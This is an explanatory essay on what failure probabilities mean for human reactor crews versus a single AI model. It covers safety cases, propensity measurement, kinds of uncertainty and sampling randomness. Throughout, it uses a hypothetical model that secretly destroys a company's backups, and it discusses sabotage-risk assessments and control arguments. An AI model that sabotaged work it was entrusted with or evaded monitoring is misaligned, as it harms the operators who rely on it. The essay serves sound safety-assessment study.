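# What a failure probability means for a single AI model and for a population of human operators

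## Failure probabilities, kinds of uncertainty and propensity claims

A failure probability is the chance, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, that a person, machine or procedure will go wrong. Safety engineers use failure probabilities to judge whether a nuclear plant, an aircraft or a railway is safe enough to run, and assign them to people as well as equipment. A human error probability is the number of errors of a given type divided by the number of opportunities to make them, or an estimate of that ratio. AI developers and the organisations that check their work now make similar statements about AI models, for instance that a model is unlikely to sabotage the work its users give it.

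"The operator errs with probability 0.01" and "the model sabotages with probability 0.01" may mean different things, even though an analyst could enter either one in the same risk calculation. The first usually summarises the performance of many people on many occasions. The second concerns a single trained system, and it could mean either that the model sabotages about one task in every hundred or that it probably never does, with one chance in a hundred that this judgement is wrong.

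### Safety cases and the grounds for calling a model safe

Claims about what a model is likely to do often form part of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that using a system in a particular setting will probably not do serious harm, and notes that six industries in the UK use the method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system; evidence as test results and other data; and an argument as what connects the evidence to the claim. In Clymer and colleagues' safety cases for AI, the top claim is that the estimated probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

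Suppose a company lets a model administer its servers, and the model might secretly destroy the backups. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. To support this argument, a red team (people who look for ways to make the system cause harm) designs tasks the model would have to master before it could destroy the backups secretly, and shows that it fails them even after extra training aimed at success. The developer could instead concede that the model has the skill but argue that permissions and monitoring would stop the attempt, which is a control argument. To test this one, the red team assumes that the model pursues the most effective harmful strategy available and checks whether the safeguards hold.

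In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could destroy the backups but argues that it will not, because it consistently behaves as intended. This is the only one of the three grounds that is a propensity claim, a claim that a model is unlikely to behave harmfully even when it can. Clymer and colleagues list another possibility for very advanced systems, deference, in which people rely on AI advisers that vouch for other AI systems. Deference still requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

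*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest mainly on inability, and that this would stop working as models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Propensity claims are now an important part of safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's staff used heavily for coding and data generation. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage, and it rated that risk "very low but not negligible". The rating also relied on the other two grounds, since Anthropic argued that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence and that internal monitoring reduced the risk further.

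METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage assessment and agreed with the rating, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" by August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. By then it also had stronger models to assess. A phrase such as "very low" is ambiguous in the same way as the figure 0.01. It could describe how often a model would do harm, or how strongly the assessors doubt that it would do harm at all.

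### What AI researchers mean by a propensity

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a model's capabilities, which are the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon but refuse whenever someone asks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use.

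Researchers usually measure a propensity by giving the model many prompts designed to bring it out, and reporting how often it appears. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that such a figure depends on the mix of situations in the test. They instead give each model a position θ on a scale, for example from reckless to extremely risk-averse, and give each test item a band of positions, from b₁ to b₂, within which a model tends to answer well. The probability of a good answer is then

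P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the edges of the band are, and A scales the peak to 1. One item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. The band for this item runs from −3 to 1. A model at either edge succeeds about half the time, and a model at −1 almost always does.

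In this scheme the propensity is a property of the model from which a probability follows for each item, rather than a probability itself. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that positions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which suggests that they were measuring something stable. They also moved models along the scale by changing the instructions in the prompt, so a position describes a model under given instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism and Machiavellianism. Tests for dangerous propensities are less mature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensity tests as necessary for judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, but describes the science as nascent and current tests as insufficient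 to rule out a given harmful behaviour.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds, and tossing a coin of unknown bias involves both. Aleatory uncertainty (many authors write "aleatoric") comes from chance variation between occasions. Even someone who knew exactly how often the coin lands heads could not say for sure how the next toss will fall. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. The coin's bias is fixed before the toss, but the person holding the coin does not know it yet. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the same example. A person who has flipped the coin a thousand times knows its bias far better than one who has flipped it a handful of times, but each flip is still just as random.

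A single probability can reflect both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and both seem equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the toss, a standard measure of spread, is also 0.25 for both coins. All of the fair coin's variance comes from chance, while for the bent coin chance contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and ignorance of the bias contributes the other 0.04.

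If the fair coin lands heads on the first toss, the probability of heads on the next is still 0.5. If the bent coin lands heads, the 70% bias becomes more believable than the 30% one, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. We learn less and less from further tosses. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), going from 10 observations to 1,000 reduces the uncertainty about such a quantity by a factor of 10, but the next 1,000 reduce it only by a factor of 1.41. METR's remark about Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same kind of learning, since METR learned more about the model from weeks of public use, but that use didn't make the model any safer.

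The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is clear only within a particular model of the situation, so an analyst who uses it has to say what that model treats as random. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatory would be epistemic. Some epistemic uncertainty is also hard to quantify. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) mentions the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people have little hope of agreeing on how to quantify what they do not know.

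### Three readings of a probability

There is an older dispute about what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the main positions, three of which matter for failure probabilities.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens, either in an actual series or in an imagined endless one. Such a number is easy to check against records of actual cases. The reading has trouble with single events, because a coin tossed exactly once has landed heads in 0% or 100% of its tosses, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, who developed the endless-series version, accepted this limit and held that a single person's "probability of death" has no meaning.

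Charles Sanders Peirce, and later Karl Popper, thought of probability as a physical tendency. Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit, which shows itself over a long series of throws. Popper attributed the tendency to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. This view makes sense of a probability statement about a single radium atom, but critics object that naming the tendency does little to explain what it is.

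A probability can also be a degree of belief, or credence, which is how confident a particular person is that something is true. A person whose credence in sabotage is 0.01 would regard one cent as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if sabotage occurs. Credences can concern settled facts, such as the bias of a particular coin, and two people with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences about the same fact. Even the most permissive theorists of rational belief require that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and change by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives.

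Engineers already combine these readings of probability. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that manufacturers estimate component failure rates as frequencies, from large-scale repeated tests. Nobody can do that for very rare, very severe failures of a whole system, so analysts calculate those probabilities from the component rates and from assumptions about how failures spread. The results therefore partly express what the analysts believe.

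In a safety case, a developer may claim that the probability of a certain harm is at most some figure, and then has to say how confident anyone should be in that claim. These two probabilities have different meanings. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the situation to weather forecasting. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, confidence in the forecasting process is 95%. That confidence is separate from the forecast, which may itself contain a probability. High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach. For a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components, all of which had to hold, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each.

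The word "propensity" can be confusing because it has different meanings in philosophy and AI safety. Philosophers, following Peirce and Popper, use it for a physical tendency of things like dice and atoms, which produces frequencies under repeatable conditions and has nothing to do with good or bad conduct. In AI safety, it means a tendency in a model's behaviour. Someone can make a propensity claim about a model without holding that probabilities are physical tendencies, and can state the claim as a frequency or a credence.

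### What a trained language model is

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Later stages adjust them further so that the model follows instructions and avoids harmful behaviour. The developer then normally stops changing the weights, and every copy of that version uses the same ones.

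A model's context is everything it is given before it acts, including instructions, the conversation so far, and its tools and their outputs. The computer uses the context and the weights to calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "The backup has finished, so next I will", a hypothetical model might give "verify" 0.6, "compress" 0.3 and "delete" 0.0001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. Because of sampling, two runs from the same context can produce different replies even though the weights are the same.

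To let a model act in the world, developers connect it to a scaffold, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's term for software that feeds the model information and carries out the commands in its output. Sabotage by such a system would normally involve many tokens, often across many commands, and countless different sequences would count as sabotage. The token probabilities therefore do not directly give the probability of sabotage, even though the computer calculates each one precisely enough to sample from.

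Such systems fit poorly into existing safety standards. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, separates random errors, which follow a probability distribution, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause and disappear only when someone changes the design or the procedures. It considers only systematic errors for software. Delseny and colleagues argue that software built by machine learning has both kinds of error and needs new standards.

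A model's disposition is what it would do, and how often, in each situation it could meet. The weights and the way the software samples outputs determine this disposition, but no engineer wrote it down. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what such systems can do only after training, and that behaviour varies with the prompt. No one can yet reliably read a disposition from the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not understand models' internals well enough to use them to evaluate safety rigorously, so practically all useful assessments rely on observing what the model does.

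## What a human error probability measures

Safety engineers cannot observe an operator's disposition directly either, so they estimate how reliable people are from what people have done. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out a method for doing this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The 1980 text was a draft, and the final edition followed in 1983.

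### Errors divided by opportunities

Swain and Guttmann treat a human error probability as the chance of an error each time someone performs a given task, best estimated from records of how often people have made that error and how often they could have. Suppose the maintenance staff at a group of plants had to reopen a valve 2,000 times and forgot 20 times. The human error probability for forgetting would be 20/2,000 = 0.01. Each of the 2,000 times is a demand, meaning an occasion when someone must act correctly and could fail.

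The ratio does not show who made the errors. Twenty people may have forgotten once each, or one person may have forgotten twenty times.

An error in this sense is any action outside the limits the system can tolerate, whether or not anyone is to blame. It includes deliberate departures from the rules by operators who think their own way is better, but by convention it excludes malevolent acts. Swain and Guttmann attribute most errors in nuclear plants to the work situation, such as confusing labels or awkward written procedures, and relatively few to the individual. They therefore arrange their error probabilities mainly by task and equipment. They put the probability of forgetting an item from spoken instructions at 0.001 when there is one item and 0.1 when there are five. These probabilities apply to each task on its own, and separate rules apply where one person's error makes another's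 more likely.

### The range around the figure

A typical entry in the handbook has the form ".01 (.002 to .02)". The first number is the best estimate. The numbers in brackets are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so Swain and Guttmann think there is about a 10% chance that the error probability lies outside that range. They add that other analysts could propose different values.

The range combines differences between people and between their working conditions with the assessors' uncertainty about their own estimate, and the entry does not separate the two. If every crew errs at nearly the same rate and the assessors are unsure what it is, more data would shrink the range, but if the assessors already know the crews well and some err ten times as often as others, the range would stay as wide.

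Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) explain in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data* that THERP assumes a lognormal distribution of error probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities therefore follow a bell curve, so a value at least twice the median is as likely as one at most half the median. Analysts describe the width of the distribution by an error factor, which is the square root of the ratio of the upper bound (the 95th percentile) to the lower bound (the 5th). With a median of 0.005 and an error factor of 3, the 5th percentile is about 0.0017 and the 95th is 0.015. The mean is 0.00625, which is above the median because a few high values raise it.

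The handbook's example does not quite fit this pattern. Its lower bound is a fifth of the best estimate and its upper bound is double, but a lognormal distribution with those bounds would have a median of about 0.006, which is below the best estimate. The mismatch is less surprising given that, according to Greco and colleagues, the THERP bounds come exclusively from expert judgement.

### Differences between tasks and between crews

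Greco and colleagues wanted to estimate the real variation from data. Analysts usually sort observations into categories defined by the type of task and by conditions such as time pressure or the quality of the instruments. One category might be diagnosing a fault from a written procedure while one instrument contradicts the others. In a made-up data set, crews fail 3 times in 50 when the fault is a broken tube in a steam generator, and 7 times in 50 when it is a small leak of reactor coolant. Pooling the data gives 10 failures in 100 attempts, or 0.1. This hides the difference between the two faults (0.06 and 0.14), as well as any differences due to plants' alarm displays or crews' ways of working.

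Their model keeps these differences in three steps:

1. Each specific task in the category has its own error probability. The logarithms of these probabilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σₜ.
2. Each crew has its own error probability on that task, scattered around the task's value. On the logarithmic scale this scatter has standard deviation σ_c.
3. The crew then succeeds or fails by chance, with its own probability of failure.

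The total spread σ of crews' error probabilities across the category follows from

σ² = σₜ² + σ_c².

For example, if σₜ is 0.4 and σ_c is 0.3, σ is 0.5, which corresponds to an error factor of about 2.3. The third step matters because even a crew with a fixed error probability will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task.

To compare this with pooling, Greco and colleagues generated artificial data from a population they had specified, in which 90% of error probabilities lay between 0.025 and 0.1. After 1,000 simulated attempts with 58 failures, the pooled analysis gave a range of 0.046 to 0.071. This was a good estimate of the population average of about 0.055. But many crews' error probabilities lay outside that range, so anyone who took it for the range across crews would be overconfident. More data makes this worse, because the pooled range narrows around the average while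 the crews still differ as much as before. The new model gave a range of 0.011 to 0.138, which was too wide but covered the true range.

Each simulated crew attempted the task only once, which Greco and colleagues describe as the least informative case. Single attempts by separate crews can reveal the average failure rate but not how much crews differ, because identical crews and varied crews with the same average would produce the same pattern of failures. The width of the model's range therefore still depended heavily on its starting assumptions. Measuring the spread between crews requires watching the same crews repeatedly. The model also treats a crew's results on different tasks as independent, so it does not allow for some crews being worse at everything.

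The choice between the two analyses matters when an engineer applies general data to a particular plant. Suppose two of the plant's ten crews fail a task that crews elsewhere fail about 5% of the time. An engineer who starts from the narrow pooled range will barely change the estimate, because that range allows for little difference between plants. An engineer who starts from the wider range will move the estimate much further towards the plant's own record.

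### When the average is the right number

Consider a population in which nine crews in ten err on 0.001 of demands and one in ten errs on 0.091. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01,

although no crew errs at that rate. The good crews are ten times better than the average and the weak ones about nine times worse.

For a company that runs many plants and rotates its crews among them, 0.01 is the right number. Over 10,000 demands shared evenly among the crews, the company should expect about 100 errors. Assuming that every crew errs at 0.01 would give the same total, although about 91 of the 100 errors would actually come from the weak crews.

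A plant with one permanent crew has an error probability of either 0.001 or 0.091. An engineer who knows only that the crew comes from this population should still give 0.01 as the probability of an error on the next demand. As with the bent coin, that number partly reflects the engineer's uncertainty about which kind of crew the plant has, and treating it as the crew's own error probability gives wrong answers to other questions. The table compares this plant with one whose crew is known to have an error probability of 0.01, assuming that each crew's errors are independent of one another.

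| Question about one permanent crew | Crew errs at 0.01 | Crew drawn from the mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error on the next demand | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one error in 100 demands | 63% | 19% |
| Chance of an error on the second demand if the first went wrong | 1% | 8.3% |

The plant whose crew comes from a mixed population is more likely to get through 100 demands without an error, because its crew is probably good. But a single error raises the probability that the crew is weak from 10% to 91%, and the engineer should then expect many more errors.

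### What crews did in simulators

Real accidents are too rare to show how much crews differ, so researchers have studied crews in control-room simulators. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), on human reliability analysis (HRA), reports the largest comparison of this kind. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden research simulator in Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. Each accident had a standard version and a harder one.

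One accident was a broken tube in a steam generator, the equipment that uses heat from the reactor to make steam. In the standard version, 13 of the 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in time, and the other did so late. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing. Seven of the 14 crews missed the time limit.

In the other accident, the steam generators lost their water supply and the crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry. All ten crews analysed did this in the standard version. When two of the three water-level gauges gave false readings, seven of the ten failed, although all seven started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. These failure rates may be higher than those in real plants because the crews were one operator short.

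The change in conditions had a large effect, which supports Swain and Guttmann's emphasis on the situation. But crews in the same situation also behaved differently. Of the three that succeeded with the false gauges, only one worked out the readings were wrong. The other two had let the reactor pressure rise, which triggered a different instruction to start the cooling. Two of the crews that failed suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply. The NRC traced part of the variation to teamwork, including how crews divided tasks and made decisions. Most prediction methods ignored teamwork.

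*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared the performance of four crews at an American plant's training simulator with predictions from nine teams of analysts. All four crews started emergency cooling 10 to 17 minutes after the reactor shut down, well within the 45 minutes allowed. A tube then broke in a steam generator while they were still handling the first problem. The crews took 11 to 95 minutes to isolate the generator. Three of the four missed the 40-minute limit for isolating it and bringing the pressure under control, though only one let the pressure rise far enough to open a relief valve. In another simulated accident, all four failed to start a backup pump within the seven to nine minutes available.

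These results show that crews vary, but they do not give an error probability for any particular crew, because each crew met each version of an accident only once. If seven of 14 crews fail, half the crews might always fail and the rest never, or every crew might fail half the time. The samples are also small. NRC calculated that no failures in 14 attempts is compatible with an error probability anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.13.

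### Whether differences between crews are chance

Most methods describe an average operator or crew and count departures from the average as aleatory uncertainty. In *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, Joe and Boring (2014) argue that these differences are epistemic, because they have causes that researchers can measure in advance. They cite a review which found that crews who followed procedures word for word were faster at simple tasks but slower at complex ones, while crews from workplaces with a looser approach tended to show the opposite pattern. Other research linked crew members' emotional stability to their later performance.

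If such traits predict errors, an analyst who measured them could identify the crews more likely to fail, and some of the apparent randomness would disappear. Joe and Boring also think that the true distribution of error probabilities often has several peaks. The population of good and weak crews above is an extreme case, with one peak at 0.001 and another at 0.091. A lognormal curve has only one peak, so it would describe that population badly.

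There is a good argument that reactor operators vary less than people in general, and Joe and Boring accept much of it. A rigorous curriculum screens operators for mental capacity, and extensive training then makes them more alike. In well-understood situations, Joe and Boring see no reason to expect similar crews with the same control room and procedures to perform very differently. Swain and Guttmann add that a plant would soon notice a very error-prone person and would retrain, reassign or dismiss them.

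Selection and training work best on tasks that people perform often. A plant will soon notice a crew that forgets one valve in eleven, but it has few chances to discover which crews would handle a rare emergency badly. The crews in the Halden study practised starting emergency cooling after a loss of water only once every six years, and normally without false gauge readings. The case for treating crews as interchangeable is therefore strong for routine work but weak for the unusual accidents in which the simulator studies found so much variation.

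Even if every worker has the same error probability, some will have worse records than others by chance. According to Swain and Guttmann, early twentieth-century researchers labelled some industrial workers accident-prone because they had more accidents than their colleagues. Later analysis of the same data showed that these workers did not have significantly more accidents than chance would produce.

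Whether crew differences count as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on the question. If a different crew may be on duty at each demand, chance determines which crew responds, and an analyst can treat the differences as aleatory, as Greco and colleagues do. If a plant has one permanent crew, the same differences reflect what the engineer doesn't know about that crew, and Joe and Boring's description fits better. Greco and colleagues partly accept the epistemic view, since they say that some crew characteristics count as aleatory only because current models cannot predict their effects. Even a perfect model of the crew's traits would leave some randomness, because people's alertness and attention vary from day to day.

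### How much of the figure comes from counting

The formula divides errors by opportunities, but often nobody has counted both. Swain and Guttmann use "human error probability" for any estimate, including one based on judgement. Where they have no data on a task, they may borrow a figure from another task that requires similar behaviour. They give 0.9 as the probability that a supervisor will wrongly believe an operator has carried out an instruction, because they allow a 0.1 chance that some other sign will reveal the mistake. They give 0.5, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, as the probability that a worker will misuse a checklist by ticking off several items at once. They add in a footnote that some reviewers thought workers would use checklists correctly less than half the time.

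Judgement has an even larger role in the ranges. Of the methods that Greco and colleagues discuss, only HEART derives its ranges from published data on human performance. All the others rely mainly on expert judgement.

The simulator studies show how far such judgements can differ. For the broken-tube accidents, predictions for the same task differed by up to a factor of about 100, even after NRC set aside the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, the factor was about 10. Many methods also underestimated the failure rate on the hardest tasks. Forester and colleagues found less disagreement between their teams, but some teams that used the same method reached similar figures for different reasons. Every team assessed the same tasks, so the variation in these predictions comes from the analysts and their methods.

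Two programmes, SACADA and HuREX, record how crews perform in simulators so that error counts can gradually replace judgement. This will be easiest for common errors. Greco and colleagues estimate that a few hundred observations can give useful results for error probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.001, but that lower probabilities could need more than 10,000 observations in a single category, unless analysts start from informative assumptions.

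A human error probability refers to how often a population of operators would fail, but analysts often can't get it by counting failures. The figure may be close to an observed frequency for a routine task with good records, but for a rare emergency it is usually an expert's judgment about how often crews would fail. Even then, the expert can be right or wrong about the population of crews, and anyone who doubts the figure can test more crews in a simulator. But the figure describes a particular crew only to the extent that crews are alike on that task.

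## How a fixed system can have a failure rate

Crews differ from one another and have good and bad days, so they fail on some occasions and not on others. Ordinary software has neither kind of variation. Every copy of a program follows the same instructions and gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the probability of failure on any one input is either 0 or 1. Safety engineers still give such programs failure rates like 1 in 1,000, and their reasoning also works for language models once it includes a second source of chance.

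### An urn full of inputs

The reasoning goes back to Jacob Bernoulli, whose book on probability was published in 1713, after his death. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* applies his picture of an urn to computer programs. Each time the records show that a program in use received an input, a ball labelled with that input goes into the urn. The ball is white if the program handled the input correctly and black if it failed. An input that arrived often therefore has more balls than a rare one. Someone then draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs.

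A program's possible inputs can be represented as balls in an urn, with black balls for the inputs on which it fails. No ball ever changes colour, because the program always does the same thing with the same input. Chance comes only from which ball a person draws. The probability of drawing a black ball is the share of black balls in the urn, which is the program's failure rate.

Suppose a program has to shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. In 90% of the cases where it is needed, only a pump has failed; in 9.9%, the plant has only lost outside power; and in 0.1%, both have happened at once. If the program always works in the first two situations and always fails in the third, its failure rate is 0.001. At another plant, where the two faults coincide in 1% of cases, the same program has a failure rate of 0.01. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and the inputs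 it receives.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 assumes that software has only systematic errors, which have definite causes. Such software can still fail at unpredictable times, because nobody knows when the input that triggers an error will arrive.

### Three conditions

A series of draws from the urn is a Bernoulli process, meaning each trial has two possible outcomes, the probabilities stay the same, and no trial affects the next. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood say that software and its records generally have to meet several conditions before developers can look up a failure rate from the hours or demands the software has handled without failing. They warn that many developers want to look up the rate without checking these conditions. The three most important conditions concern the inputs, the starting state and the detection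 of failures.

The inputs must arrive with the same frequencies in future use as in the records. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the frequencies be identical, and give the example of a maintenance mode, which some critical software has. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software normally fails at its proper job while in it. The records supplied to a new customer will usually contain no such inputs. If the customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even if the inputs match the records in every other way.

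The program must also start each demand in the same state. If it keeps something in memory from earlier demands, it could handle an input correctly once and fail on the same input later. It can still use memory within a demand. For example, a program that reacts to a fast rise in temperature has to store recent readings. An analyst can treat the whole series of readings as one input, as long as the program resets before the next series.

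Finally, someone must detect every failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the example of a blind person who draws the balls and guesses each one's colour. Even if every ball is white, about half the reports will be "black", and drawing more balls will not correct the error. Testers of real software are more likely to miss failures than to report false ones, which makes the program look better than it is. Tests of AI models can break all three conditions in ways that tests of a reactor's shutdown program usually do not.

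### How many demands without a failure

If the conditions hold, a tester can calculate how many demands a program must handle without failure to support a claim about its failure rate. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, includes a table of these numbers. To claim that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, the tester needs about 3,000 demands without failure for 95% confidence and about 4,600 for 99%.

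Both figures follow from one formula. If r is the failure rate, the program gets through one demand with probability 1 − r, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a program with a failure rate of 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives about 4,603. For a small failure rate r, the number of demands needed is about 3/r at 95% confidence and 4.6/r at 99%, so supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many demands as supporting one of 1 in 1,000.

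A program with this failure rate takes 1,000 demands on average to fail for the first time, but it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands without failing. A test of that length is therefore too short to support the claim at 95% confidence, even if the program never fails. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 demands in total to support the same claim at that confidence.

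The 95% describes how well the test catches bad programs. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands or more often will pass at most 5% of the time. The tester's confidence that a passing program is good enough should also depend on what else the tester knows about it.

### The second source of chance

For a language model, the input is the context. As with the temperature readings, the whole conversation so far counts as one context, so the model does not need a separate memory. But a language model can succeed on one run and fail on another with the same context, because the software samples each token at random.

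*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* suggests treating everything after a random step in a program as a set of separate programs, one for each possible outcome of the step. The number of programs multiplies with every random step, so the method soon becomes impractical, and a language model takes a random step at every token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

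It is easier to run the model many times from the same context and count. The per-context probability, p(x), is the share of repeated runs from context x in which the model fails. The operating conditions, D(x), are how often each context occurs in the use that the claim is about. The failure rate is the average of the per-context probabilities, weighted by how often each context occurs:

r = Σ D(x) p(x).

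For ordinary software, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the formula gives the share of black balls in the urn. For a language model, p(x) can also be anything in between, as if each ball came with its own biased coin and a toss after the draw decided whether the model failed.

Take the model that administers a company's servers and might destroy the backups. Suppose that 90% of its tasks are routine and it never destroys backups in them. In another 9% the disks are nearly full, and it destroys backups in 1 run in 1,000. In the last 1%, deleting the backups is the only way to finish on time, and it does so in 1 run in 20. The failure rate is

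0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00059,

or about 6 in 10,000. About 85% of the failures come from the rarest kind of task.

The figures in the standard still apply if the tester draws a new context at random for each demand and runs the model on it once. The model then fails on each demand with probability r, and the tester doesn't need to know how much of r comes from the contexts and how much from the model's sampling.

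For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, x can stand for the context at the start of the task. Then p(x) covers everything that varies afterwards. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token can lead to a different command, which returns a different result and changes every later step. Two runs that start identically may therefore end with different actions in the world.

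### Turning the sampling randomness down

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the sampling adds. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities the model calculated. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. The model should then behave like ordinary software, with p(x) equal to 0 or 1 in every context.

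In practice, some randomness often remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services can give different replies to the same request even at temperature 0. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes the company's experiment, in which 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies. The replies first diverged around the 103rd token.

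The cause was that servers process several users' requests together in batches. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also matter, and that small rounding differences early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to different final answers.

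Agents have further sources of variation that no temperature setting removes. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, the time of day and tools that sometimes fail to respond. Even if an engineer controlled all of these, users would still send different requests, so the randomness in D(x) would remain.

Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Suppose the next token decides whether the model deletes the backups. If "delete" has a probability of 0.4 and "keep" has 0.6, greedy decoding reduces the failure probability p(x) from 0.4 to 0. If the probabilities are the other way round, it raises p(x) from 0.6 to 1. The failure rate across all inputs could therefore go up or down.

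Even the sampling is not strictly random. The software draws tokens using a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal show that once the seed, the weights, the context and the numerical details of the calculation are all fixed, so is the reply. An analyst could therefore count the seed as part of the input, which would make the language model ordinary software with a much larger urn and the same failure rate. But users normally don't choose or know the seed, so it makes more sense to treat sampling as chance.

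### Two models with the same failure rate

Very different models can have the same failure rate, r. For example, an "even" model fails in 1 run in 1,000 whatever the context, while a "patchy" model always fails in 1 context in 1,000 and never in the others. If all contexts are equally common, both models have an r of 0.001.

| Question | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in one run from a random context | 0.1% | 0.1% |
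| Chance of no failures in 3,000 runs, each from a new random context | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one failure in ten runs from the same random context | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a retry from the same context fails after a first failure | 0.1% | 100% |

A test that runs each context once cannot distinguish the two models, however many contexts it includes. It has the same weakness as Greco and colleagues' simulated data, in which each crew attempted the task only once. The tester has to run the same contexts repeatedly.

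Ten retries produce 0.01 failures on average with either model. The even model's failures are nearly always single and spread over about 1% of contexts, while the patchy model fails all ten times in 0.1% of contexts. A company that runs every task twice and accepts the result if either run succeeds would cut the even model's failure rate to one in a million, but would gain nothing with the patchy model.

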